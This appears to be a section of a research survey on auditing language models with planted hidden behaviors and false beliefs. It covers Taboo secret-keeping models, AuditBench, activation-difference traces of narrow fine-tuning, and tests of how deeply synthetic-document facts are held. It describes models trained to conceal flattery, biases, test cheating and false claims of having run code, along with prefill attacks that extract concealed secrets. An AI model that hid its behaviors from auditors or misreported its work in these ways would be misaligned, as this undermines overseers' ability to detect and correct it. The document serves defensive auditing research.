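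The training data for the Taboo models never contain the secret word, so the researchers tested whether the models had worked it out. They asked each model to choose any word and give hints for it. A model that has learned "gold" should keep giving hints for gold. The other families had their own tests, and all three families performed about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt. This is good evidence that the planted content was in the models.

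The auditor was a smaller language model. It was given the kind of secret to look for, such as a specific word, along with one exchange with the model and the output of one method. It had one guess each for the word and the gender, and five for the coded instruction, where GPT-4 rated how close the best guess came. Scores are hard to compare across families because of these differences, and because random guessing would get the gender right half the time but the word almost never.

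The most effective techniques needed no access to activations. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related technique has the model write the user's next message, because it may have learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. When the auditor asked directly for the secret, these techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and for coded instructions. They did much worse on Taboo, where fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, but improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

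The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in most cases, though less. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original model, and it generally did not help the auditor. The useful signal therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning. The coded instruction was a partial exception, since the original Llama could already partly decode it.

Almost no method worked when the Taboo models were asked direct questions. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret word at all, so its activations contain nothing to find. This is plausible, and it implies that the choice of prompt can determine whether a white-box method has any chance of working.

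An earlier draft reported much better results for white-box methods on Taboo. The researchers had trained those models only on the secret-keeping conversations, which biased the activations toward the secret. For the later version they added ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret-keeping ones, and the advantage disappeared. The secret and the methods were the same in both versions, so the first draft overstated how well the methods work because its training data had no unrelated conversations.

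Cywiński and colleagues note that a person or a capable language model might discover these secrets in a longer conversation. The tests compare techniques under tight restrictions, and don't show that an auditor needs those techniques.

### AuditBench

To find out how much the result depends on the behavior and the training recipe, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They planted each behavior using either documents or transcripts, then trained the model to conceal it using either good examples alone or KTO, which produced 56 models in total. The behaviors include flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

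All the models play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. For each behavior, the researchers generated 40,000 documents about its discovery in PRISM-4, or 6,000 transcripts. Half of the transcripts start from ordinary messages, so the model also learns how to act when the behavior isn't called for. Before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts.

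The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it has one more tool. It logs its observations and ends with up to ten guesses, which a language model grades for whether any matches the planted behavior. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

#### Results by tool

The best tools overall were black-box tools in which a helper model writes a large, varied set of prompts and the agent receives all of them with the target's responses. White-box tools helped with some behaviors. For example, one model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. For the version trained on documents and the milder concealment data, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with the activation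 oracle. The sparse autoencoders helped because they showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. Two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 runs.

To expose the model that favors Anthropic researchers, the agent needed a tool that makes the target write messages as if it were the user. No white-box tool helped. The target wrote messages in which users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, and when the agent tried saying the same, the favoritism appeared. The agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version, both with the milder concealment training.

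These scores measure the agent as well as the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, it never did so. In other cases the agent used a tool but didn't follow up on the results. For example, sparse autoencoders on a model that cheats on programming problems turned up features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some tools also misled the agent. Steering the target toward honesty often made the target report faults it didn't have, and on one group of models this steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with plain chatting.

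A poor result may therefore reflect one implementation of a method rather than the method itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool that finds the steering vector from different contrasting examples than the original tool and applies it differently. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, the agent found about 83% to 91% of the behaviors with the new tool, compared with 35% to 39% with the original. But models trained on documents are easier to audit, so the new tool might do less well on the rest of the benchmark.

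#### Results by training recipe

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its runs on models trained on documents and the milder concealment data. It succeeded in 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and KTO, although the list of behaviors was the same. In this harder group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chatting, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only the easier group would have recommended tools that gave little or no benefit on the harder one.

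Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which recipe comes closest to a future deployed model, and sensibly recommend testing on models from many recipes. Their comparison of recipes doesn't show that the recipe itself changed how the models represent their behaviors. Szablewski and colleagues point out that the versions may also differ in how often they show the behavior, which AuditBench doesn't explicitly equalize.

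### Checking for the stated behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their models show the planted behaviors by scoring responses from 1 to 10. All 56 models scored above the original Llama. They also trained a smaller set on Qwen3-14B and concluded that these models display their behaviors too.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the smaller models, using criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger that behavior. It also had to do so more often than the original Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favor Russia.

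The two results are compatible, since an average score can rise while most responses stay ordinary. A subtle bias can also be hard to recognize in a single response, so a model that fails the test may still have been changed by its training. Still, a tool that misses a behavior in one of these six models may have had very little to find. The test doesn't cover the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results, and it would be worth repeating on them.

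Kane and colleagues ran this check because they needed reliable models to test their own method. Their method fine-tunes a suspect model on blatant examples of a behavior but updates only a small random share of the weights. A model that already has a hidden tendency toward the behavior should pick it up more easily. The method separated all seven verified models from the original Qwen, most clearly when the researchers updated 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights.

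Kane and colleagues then tried it on behaviors nobody had planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on examples of each behavior. With 5% of the adapter's weights, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero.

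A comparison between models helps address the objection that false claims about code might be easier to learn than angry outbursts. Gemma 3 27B is known to express distress over long conversations, and it readily learned to do so from 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, whereas two models without the tendency did not. For natural behaviors like these, the answer key comes from earlier observation. It is less complete than a set of training documents, because finding no angry responses doesn't rule out that an untried prompt would produce one.

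## Whether planted content is unusually conspicuous

*Salience* is how strongly planted content shows up where it isn't relevant. It can appear in the model's responses, which is called leakage. For example, a model trained on a false fact about baking cakes might bring up oven temperatures when someone asks for career advice, and an auditor may then find the fact without much help from any method. Salience can also appear only in the model's activations, when they carry information about the content while the model reads unrelated text but its responses look normal. Salience in the activations can make white-box methods look better than they are.

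### Reading the topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured inward salience in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They applied model diffing to text that had nothing to do with the planted content. They ran a planted model and its reference model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and compared them at the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences at each token position j:

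δ̄(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ h_planted(ℓ, j, i) − h_reference(ℓ, j, i) ]

Here ℓ is the middle layer, i indexes the texts, and N is 10,000. Averaging mostly cancels differences specific to particular texts, leaving the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of the text. The first few tokens provide almost no context, so little in the text would lead the model to represent baking.

The researchers interpret δ̄ with three methods, which they collectively call the Activation Difference Lens. One is the logit lens. Another is a Patchscope, which uses the model itself to express a vector in words. The researcher writes a prompt of repetitions, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", ends it with a question mark, and replaces the model's activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ̄. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating the last item, so its prediction shows which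 tokens δ̄ most resembles. Because the choice of example words affects the result, the researchers used three sets of words and kept only tokens that ranked high with all three.

For a cake model with one billion weights, the Patchscope's top token was "Culinary", with a probability of about 52%. Its top tokens also included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". A language model given each model's planted content then judged which of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of planted content. The logit lens gave similar but weaker results.

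Raw activations gave far fewer relevant tokens, even when they came from the planted model. An auditor without a reference model would therefore find these traces much harder to see, and a method that doesn't subtract a reference model's activations gets less of an unfair advantage from them.

The third way is steering, in which the researchers added δ̄ to the planted model's activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. They used the greatest strength that kept its answers coherent. When they asked the small cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a cake-baking method. Across the planted models, the steered text closely resembled the fine-tuning data.

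The study covers 33 models with planted content, ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty contain false facts planted with synthetic documents, and six are Taboo models, which give hints for a secret word. Another six were trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which makes a model misbehave in other areas too. The last acquired a preference for cats from number sequences generated by a model with that preference. Its training data never mention cats, but the Patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

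The traces extend beyond the first five tokens. Minder and colleagues examined the first 128 positions and found that later ones generally carried less information, although the most informative position varied. They also tested other layers in two small models and found that relevant tokens became more common in deeper layers, while steering worked best in the middle layer.

### What an auditor gains from the traces

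To measure how much the traces reveal, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. It received the token lists for all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. In one version, it could also send up to five prompts to both the planted model and the reference model. The comparison agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more, but got no information from activations. None of the agents got a hint about the subject.

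A second language model graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5. For a false fact, a grade of 2 required naming the rough topic, such as baking, and higher grades required some of the specific claims.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% of models |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
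| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences was more than twice as successful at finding the broad objective. The researchers put its advantage on specific details at over 30 times, but this compares 30% with about 1%, and the better agent still missed most of the details in the majority of models. For the small cake model, this agent described a focus on technical culinary instruction and scientific cooking terms, which earned a 3. An auditor who learned this would know to ask about baking, but would still need to discover the false temperature.

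A less capable agent did at least as well with the same information. In a single run with a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, the agent found the broad objective for 97% of the models and reached a grade of 4 for 60%. The chat-only version did so for 12% and 6%. The traces are evidently plain enough to read with little skill.

Chat alone was enough to identify the Taboo models' training in the guessing game, because their answers openly described it. The agent's advantage therefore comes from the other models, whose ordinary answers revealed less.

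Language models graded the results, so the researchers repeated much of the grading with other models. The graders agreed closely on the agents' descriptions. They agreed less about which tokens were relevant, and GPT-5 mini, which graded the main results, marked the most tokens as relevant. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but every grader found many more relevant tokens in the activation differences than in raw activations.

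### Comparison with ordinary training

These results would matter less if all further training left equally readable traces. Minder and colleagues checked this by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three models with up to eight billion weights. The activation differences mostly revealed no more about chat training than raw activations did. The notable exception was one position in a Qwen model, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "under the circumstance". It isn't clear that these phrases are related to chat training.

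This evidence is weaker than it appears. Chat training has no single topic, so it is hard to say which words would count as a trace of it. The researchers also had no access to the developers' training data, so they used a public chat dataset as a stand-in and gave the grader only a generic description of chat training.

They found a middle case in three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. The training examples for these models were more varied than the synthetic documents, and the traces were much fainter. The agent that saw activation differences still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts, even when it could not send any prompts. When it could send five, it lost most of that advantage. It could not send images, and it often got sidetracked describing pictures in words and asking the models about them.

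In the most persuasive comparison, the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model's activations, instead of the chat model's, from those of chat models with planted facts. The difference then included the effects of all the developer's post-training as well as the planted fact. For five facts in each of two models, the agent did about as well as before, although the traces were somewhat weaker. A fact planted in one short stage of fine-tuning was therefore easier to read from the activations than everything the developer had taught the model after pretraining.

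These experiments compare one kind of training with another. They don't compare a planted fact with a natural one, such as the true baking temperature, because that would require a reference model that is identical except that it never learned the natural fact. The evidence shows that narrow fine-tuning changes a model conspicuously. To compare a planted fact with the model's other knowledge, researchers use tests of belief.

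### Overfitting to a single topic

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that help on its training data but not elsewhere. Every synthetic document for the cake model is about baking, so the model can lower its loss by favoring baking regardless of the input. Nothing in the training data penalizes this bias on other subjects, as Cloud and Slocum argued in *narrow finetuning is different*.

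If this explanation is right, removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, the researchers ran a planted model and its reference model side by side on the same text. At every token, they replaced the part of the planted model's activation that lay along δ̄ with the same part of the reference model's activation:

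h′ = P·h_reference + (I − P)·h_planted, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P projects a vector onto δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The effect of the shift is the loss with this replacement minus the loss without it. A positive number means the planted model predicts the text worse without the shift.

Interfering with any direction might raise the loss, so the researchers used as controls the differences between the reference model's activations at randomly chosen tokens of chat text. Random vectors would have been too lenient a test, because many point in directions the model barely uses. Replacing the component along the control directions generally had little effect.

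They tested small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and averaged the results over three false facts. In all three models, removing the shift clearly raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss for Llama and Qwen, as the explanation predicts, but raised it slightly for Gemma, by about as much as the control directions did. The researchers attribute the Gemma result to fine-tuning having moved the model's activations so far from the original that any replacement disrupts the model. That may be correct, but the prediction about ordinary text held in only two of the three models.

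The experiment shows that the shift is useful on the fine-tuning documents and, in two models, harmful elsewhere. It doesn't establish that the shared topic caused the shift, and the researchers say the mechanism remains unclear. The cat model is hard to fit into their account because its training data are lists of numbers, so anything its examples have in common must be less obvious than a topic.

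Adapters don't appear to be the cause. The researchers trained models on three of the facts again, updating all the weights, and found slightly stronger traces than with adapters. In one fully fine-tuned Gemma model, the Patchscope produced relevant tokens from the model's own activations, without subtraction.

### Mixing in unrelated text

If a single shared topic causes the shift, other topics in the training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact and added 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary web documents. They used three models with one to two billion weights and three facts: the cake fact, a false result for an abortion vote in Kansas, and a false account of a drug's approval. They also measured how strongly each model had adopted its fact by averaging its scores on a multiple-choice test, open-ended questions, and a test in which the model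 reads a true and a false account and decides which is more likely.

Even 4,000 web documents made the traces much weaker. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, steered text resembled the fine-tuning data hardly more than unsteered text did, though a few relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model. The researchers also repeated their replacement experiment on the models trained with 80,000 web documents. The shift had about half its former effect on the fine-tuning documents, which suggests that the web text reduced both the shift's visibility and the model's reliance on it.

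In Llama, the traces fell to the baseline with only 4,000 web documents, but the model also adopted the false facts less strongly. This weakening was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore come from a weaker planted fact. Without the belief score, readers would miss this and Llama's result would look like the most successful of the three.

Mixing had less effect on the models trained on bad advice. When the researchers retrained these models with unrelated chat data mixed in, an agent given activation differences still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The models also still misbehaved at similar rates, so their misbehavior isn't just a side effect of training only on bad advice.

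The researchers now describe the remedy more cautiously. In the conference abstract, they wrote that mixing in pretraining data was enough to remove the bias. In the March 2026 revision, they say that it mostly removes the bias and that they can't be sure there are no further issues. Their caution is justified, since mixing didn't reliably help in later experiments with other training recipes.

As a more direct remedy, the researchers fine-tuned models while removing the components of their activations along the five δ̄ vectors, so that training could not use those directions. But clear traces remained, and the agent's task became harder for only one of three models. The models may have learned a similar bias along other directions.

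### Planted facts that come up in conversation

Slocum and colleagues measured outward salience in models trained on synthetic documents. One of their false facts concerns Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The drug's real approval was controversial and it was later withdrawn, but in the planted version it had strong trial results and a unanimous vote. The researchers wrote three sets of questions that didn't ask about the drug. The first set covered closely related topics, such as how the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. The second covered distantly related topics, such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. The third covered unrelated topics but used words that might prompt the model to mention the planted fact, such as a novelist's question about how to make scenes with committees and votes emotionally moving.

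In response to the novelist, a model with planted content suggested a character named Dr. Rodriguez, whose sister had died of ALS and who was reviewing Relyvrio results that showed a 37% reduction in functional decline. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned their planted topic much more often than the original model did. The researchers counted any mention of the drug or the vote, even if the answer didn't repeat the falsehood, so their measure doesn't show how firmly the model holds the false belief.

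The researchers also told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it might be. Models trained only on synthetic documents could name some of the planted facts. They did so about as often when told that the information was true. The better explanation is therefore that models readily produce the planted fact when they have to guess, rather than that they recognize it as false.

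A single question often failed to get the model to identify the planted fact, particularly after the researchers had tried to make the fact less salient. Conversations worked better and could succeed even when a single question did not. In one test, a second language model without access to the fact spent four turns helping the first identify it.

The most effective question was whether the model had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and models often answered with their planted fact. Slocum and colleagues traced this to the synthetic documents, which contain words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text. The model that writes the documents might call a 450°F baking standard unexpected, and a model trained on thousands of such documents then associates the fact with surprise. An auditor could therefore find the fact because of how the documents were worded. The researchers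 advise checking for such shortcuts and making sure that the document writer doesn't present the fact as surprising. It would be wise to ask the cake model this question before using it to test a new method, since finding the fact shows little about the method if a single question also reveals it.

### What the remedies do to salience and belief

A remedy is useful only if the model keeps its planted content, so Slocum and colleagues measured both belief and salience. Minder and colleagues did the same for mixing.

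| Remedy | Effect on salience | Effect on belief in the planted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount of web text | Fewer stray mentions and much weaker traces in activations | Little loss in a 70-billion-weight Llama, more in a one-billion-weight Llama |
| Web text plus a masked tag | Still fewer stray mentions, and models can rarely name the fact | Little loss |
| 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000 | Much lower | Weaker, especially for egregious facts |
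| KL penalty on web text | Lower if the penalty is very large, but less effective than the tag | Very little loss |

Without the tag, a model best predicts the openings of synthetic documents by expecting the planted topic, baking, everywhere. If every synthetic document begins with the tag and no web document does, the model can learn to expect baking only after the tag. Since the model never learns to produce the tag, it rarely triggers this expectation on its own.

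Both parts of this remedy matter. When the researchers kept the tag but removed the web text, salience rose. When they kept the web text but also trained the model to predict the tag, belief weakened, most clearly on questions about the fact's consequences and in comparisons between a true and a false account. They also tried longer masked openings, including a summary of the document and its whole first third. Some of these weakened belief, and the short tag offered a good balance. Training on example conversations about the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, also worked well.

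Using fewer documents is the remedy that requires the least computation, but it weakens the model's belief in the planted fact as well as making the fact less conspicuous. Adding web text can make the fact less conspicuous while preserving the belief. When Slocum and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on 8,000 synthetic documents mixed with increasing amounts of web text, the traces in the activations weakened but the belief persisted. The disadvantage is that training on the added text takes more computation.

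The KL penalty uses web text differently. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, only on the web documents, and adds this to the loss. Training can then change the model's predictions about baking, but changing its predictions about anything else increases the loss. In a small Qwen model, the penalty reduced salience when its weight was between 100 and 1,000.

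Even with web text and the tag, the planted models still mentioned their topic somewhat more often than the original model did. It is also unclear whether the tag makes the topic less prominent in the models' activations, because Slocum and colleagues tested the tag only on the models' answers. Their activation measurements varied only the number of synthetic documents and the amount of web text. A model could learn when not to mention baking and still represent it in its activations on every page it processes. The tag would then make the test harder for an auditor who can only chat with the model, but no harder for one with access to its activations.

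## Whether planted facts are stored as deeply as natural knowledge

A model can repeat a planted fact without connecting it to anything else it has learned. Suppose the cake model answers 450°F when someone asks for the baking temperature but assumes 350°F in every other task. A method that finds 450°F in this model has found something closer to a memorized reply than to ordinary knowledge. *Storage depth* is the extent to which a planted fact generalizes, withstands challenge and is represented internally in the same way as natural knowledge. Slocum and colleagues call this "belief depth" and designed tests for each part. In this research, "belief" usually means only that a model behaves as though something were true.

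### The tests and the facts

The tests of generality check whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. For the cake fact, one task is to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe. Another is to answer questions about heat-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, which should be stricter if the ovens run hotter. A third is to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

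The robustness tests challenge the model's belief in the planted fact. In one, a system prompt tells the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to find the errors in a passage that agrees with the planted fact. In the longest, Claude 4 Sonnet debates the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade it that the fact is false. To test how the model represents the fact internally, the researchers use linear probes, which classify activations as true or false.

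Researchers planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts fall into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Facts | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending a colony can fly faster than 80 mph | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
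| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf | Contradicts reports of one recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

The researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) with weight editing and with putting the fact in the system prompt. To give prompting a fair chance, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each fact, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that worked best. Prompting also helps check the tests, because it leaves the weights and the model's original knowledge unchanged. If a prompted model passes a test, passing that test doesn't show that a fact is stored in the weights.

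### Using the fact without being asked

Models trained on documents used their planted facts widely. For example, Slocum and colleagues asked the model with the Fibonacci fact to fix a trading algorithm that was performing badly. The model cited the invented research of Dr. Marconi and wrote the Fibonacci ratios into its code. The task included a strong hint that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. In a less direct case, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

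The facts also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the training documents were in English. Adding as many as ten distracting clauses to a question didn't weaken them either. That counts against the idea that training had only taught the model to give a set answer to a familiar question.

Weight editing did poorly on all three tests of generality. Prompting did about as well as SDF, so these tests show that a model can apply a fact but not that it has stored it. On practical tasks such as writing code, both prompting and SDF worked less well for the egregious facts.

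For events after the cutoff, some of the planted models' high scores reflect what the original model would have predicted anyway. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false versions often claimed that these events never happened. The original model already rated many of these false versions as more plausible than the true ones.

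### Holding up under challenge

Prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) differ much more once someone challenges the model. One false fact was that Kansas passed its 2022 abortion amendment, which voters rejected. When the system prompt warned about training on false information, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model and the edited model both answered that it had failed.

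The researchers also showed both models a passage with the false result and said that another model with false beliefs had written it. The model trained on documents made a muddled objection to a detail about a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model immediately found the error and gave the real result. Across the 24 facts, models trained on documents usually kept their planted facts through the warning and the debate and often tried to persuade the other side, while prompted models often gave theirs up.

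The egregious facts were weaker, especially when the model had to criticize a passage. The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify that law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. These models also did poorly when they had to choose between full descriptions of the true world and the false one. A researcher who tested the gravity model only on physics problems would conclude that the false law had completely replaced the true one.

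Evidence changed the models' answers more than argument did. Pointing out that a planted fact conflicts with the model's other knowledge had little effect, and the model often gave answers vague enough to fit both. But when the model appeared to run a web search and the results described the true version in detail, belief in the planted fact fell substantially. For most kinds of fact, the original model moved about as far toward the falsehood when its search results supported it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the planted fact was shallow. Llama evidently gives detailed search results a lot of weight, even against knowledge from its original training.

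### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might expose conflicts between a planted fact and the rest of a model's knowledge. To test this, Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Two were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the cutoff. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing an exact number of tokens. In every case they told the model to think critically and look for contradictions.

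More reasoning hardly weakened the planted facts. In one transcript about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice, compared it with the planted 450°F, and settled on 450°F. Models switched between the true and planted answers during their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. When they did, they tended to move toward the truth if the planted fact was egregious and toward the falsehood if it was more plausible.

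The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. The researchers also note that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned. Reasoning didn't lead this model to reject the planted facts, but it might lead a model with better training in self-criticism to do so.

Teaching models about SDF didn't make them more resistant to it. Planted facts took hold just as strongly in models first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique. Pasting the article into the system prompt of a model that already had a planted fact made no difference either.

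### Belief and pretense

It is unclear whether these tests measure belief. Instead of definite beliefs, language models may have many separate tendencies to act as though something were true, some of which appear only in certain settings. The gravity model fits this description well. The question of whether it "really" believes the inverse-cube law may have no answer beyond a list of the situations in which it uses the law.

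*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related objection that SDF does not solve the problem of finding out what a model believes, because researchers check for a planted belief with essentially the same methods they would use on any other. It adds that a planted belief, like any other, could be role-play or depend on context. This limits the use of planted facts as an answer key, since the documents establish what researchers tried to teach but can't establish that the model took it to be true.

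A model can appear to believe something on easy tests when it is only role-playing. When Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a false fact was true, it scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. High scores on direct questions alone are therefore weak evidence of belief, because the model may be pretending.

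In a more demanding test, the researchers gave the model a reason to stop pretending by writing scenarios in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm, which the model was trained to avoid. The pretending model largely dropped the false fact, but the models trained on documents kept it much more often when the fact was subtle or concerned an event before the cutoff.

This is good evidence that those models were not following a hidden instruction to pretend. It is weaker evidence of belief, because a model might keep role-playing even when harm is at stake, perhaps because it treats the harm as part of the fiction.

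### Ordinary truth probes

Since a model can behave as though a fact were true for different reasons, researchers also examine its activations. Slocum and colleagues first built a probe from general knowledge unrelated to the planted facts. They turned entries from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, into 200 true and false statements. For example, a conversation that classifies Líneas Aéreas La Urraca, a Colombian airline, as a company is a true statement, and one that puts it in a wrong category is false. They fitted the probe to separate true statements from false ones using the activation at the last token of each statement, at layer 35 of 80.

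They then applied the probe to statements about the planted facts. For the cake fact, they turned a multiple-choice question about the baking temperature into two statements, one with the answer 450°F and one with 350°F. They counted a success for the planted fact only when the probe classified the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false, so a model that had merely become unsure about the temperature could not reliably score well.

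Fine-tuning caused the probe to classify all but the most egregious planted falsehoods as true, and the facts they contradicted as false.

However, prompted models also scored high on this test, although they abandoned their facts under pressure. The probe may respond to what the model treats as true in the current conversation, whether or not the model would keep asserting it under pressure. Adding the warning about false training lowered the scores of prompted models more than those of models trained on documents. Probing under pressure is therefore more informative than probing once.

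The results also depend on the format of the statements. On ordinary chat exchanges, the planted facts scored only moderately, and the probe often favored the false statements even in the original model. The researchers suspect that their probe, which they trained on multiple-choice answers, doesn't generalize well to chat. The strong result therefore applies mainly to multiple-choice questions.

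### A probe that looks for planted falsehoods

An ordinary probe learns one direction from other statements, so it can only show that a planted fact resembles the truth along that direction. The activations might still differ along another. To check, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not planted in the test. Each fact had its own set of true and false statements. The researchers fitted probes to the layer 15 activations to classify every statement by its truth in the real world, which meant classifying the planted falsehoods as false.

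For each test, they trained a probe on 59 of the facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probe tested on the 450°F claim about cakes, for example, was trained on the other planted falsehoods but on no statements about cakes. It could identify the claim as false only if the model represented it differently from true statements, in a way that also applied to other facts.

Most planted falsehoods failed this test. The probe separated the egregious and subtle facts, and two of the five facts about events before the cutoff, from true statements. For the other three and all the facts about events after the cutoff, the researchers found no direction that distinguished the planted falsehood from natural knowledge.

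A planted fact can fail the test even if the model represents it as true, because the probe can use any difference, including one unrelated to truth. For example, a model might represent 450°F as the correct temperature but also associate it with texts that describe their subject as surprising. If other planted falsehoods have the same association, a probe can use it to pick out 450°F. The model also may not use that difference when it produces an answer.

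The researchers planted the 20 true facts with the same document pipeline, and the probe classified them correctly. If it had labeled everything from recent synthetic documents as false, it would have gotten these facts wrong. The probe was therefore not relying only on the facts' synthetic origin or on when the model had learned them.

When the researchers left the true planted facts out of the probe's training set, the probe could use signs of synthetic origin. It then detected more of the false events before the cutoff, though it still often failed on two of them and missed all the events after the cutoff. Synthetic documents therefore leave traces of their own, but these aren't enough to detect every planted fact.

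The true planted facts cannot rule out differences between the two sets of documents. Even when the same pipeline produces both, documents about a false fact may present it as more surprising. To see what the probe was using, the researchers compared a similar probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 features that contributed most. Some were obviously related to truth, such as features for conspiracy theories and for false claims about geography. One responded to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant. Others responded to normal or conventional things, which the probe associated with truth.

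These features suggest that the probe combined signs of falsehood with signs of strangeness. The features for normal things may reflect the many expressions of surprise in the synthetic documents. The conspiracy feature may reflect the facts' subject matter. One false fact, that Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall, would resemble a conspiracy theory however well the model had learned it.

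The result applies less directly to the main models because the researchers used the smaller Llama and trained it without the usual web text. Both choices saved computation, since planting 40 facts at once takes a lot of it. Leaving out the web text may have made the planted facts easier to separate than those in the 70-billion-weight models. A linear probe at one layer can also miss differences that a more complex classifier would find, so even the facts that passed may still differ from natural knowledge.

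### Facts switched on by a prompt

SDF needs a separate training run for each set of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tries to train one model that will accept any fact from its prompt. The researchers train it on documents about many different facts, and before each document they put a tag containing the fact it is about. After training, they put a new fact in the tag and use the model as an ordinary assistant. The model should treat the new fact as its own knowledge, so an answer doesn't count if the model mentions the tag or prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

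On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences and on numerical estimates, it did nearly as well as models trained on each fact separately, except with events after the cutoff. SDF is very effective for such events, but in this experiment the model tended to name the prompt as its source. According to the researchers, the model attributes these events to the context because it has no earlier knowledge of them.

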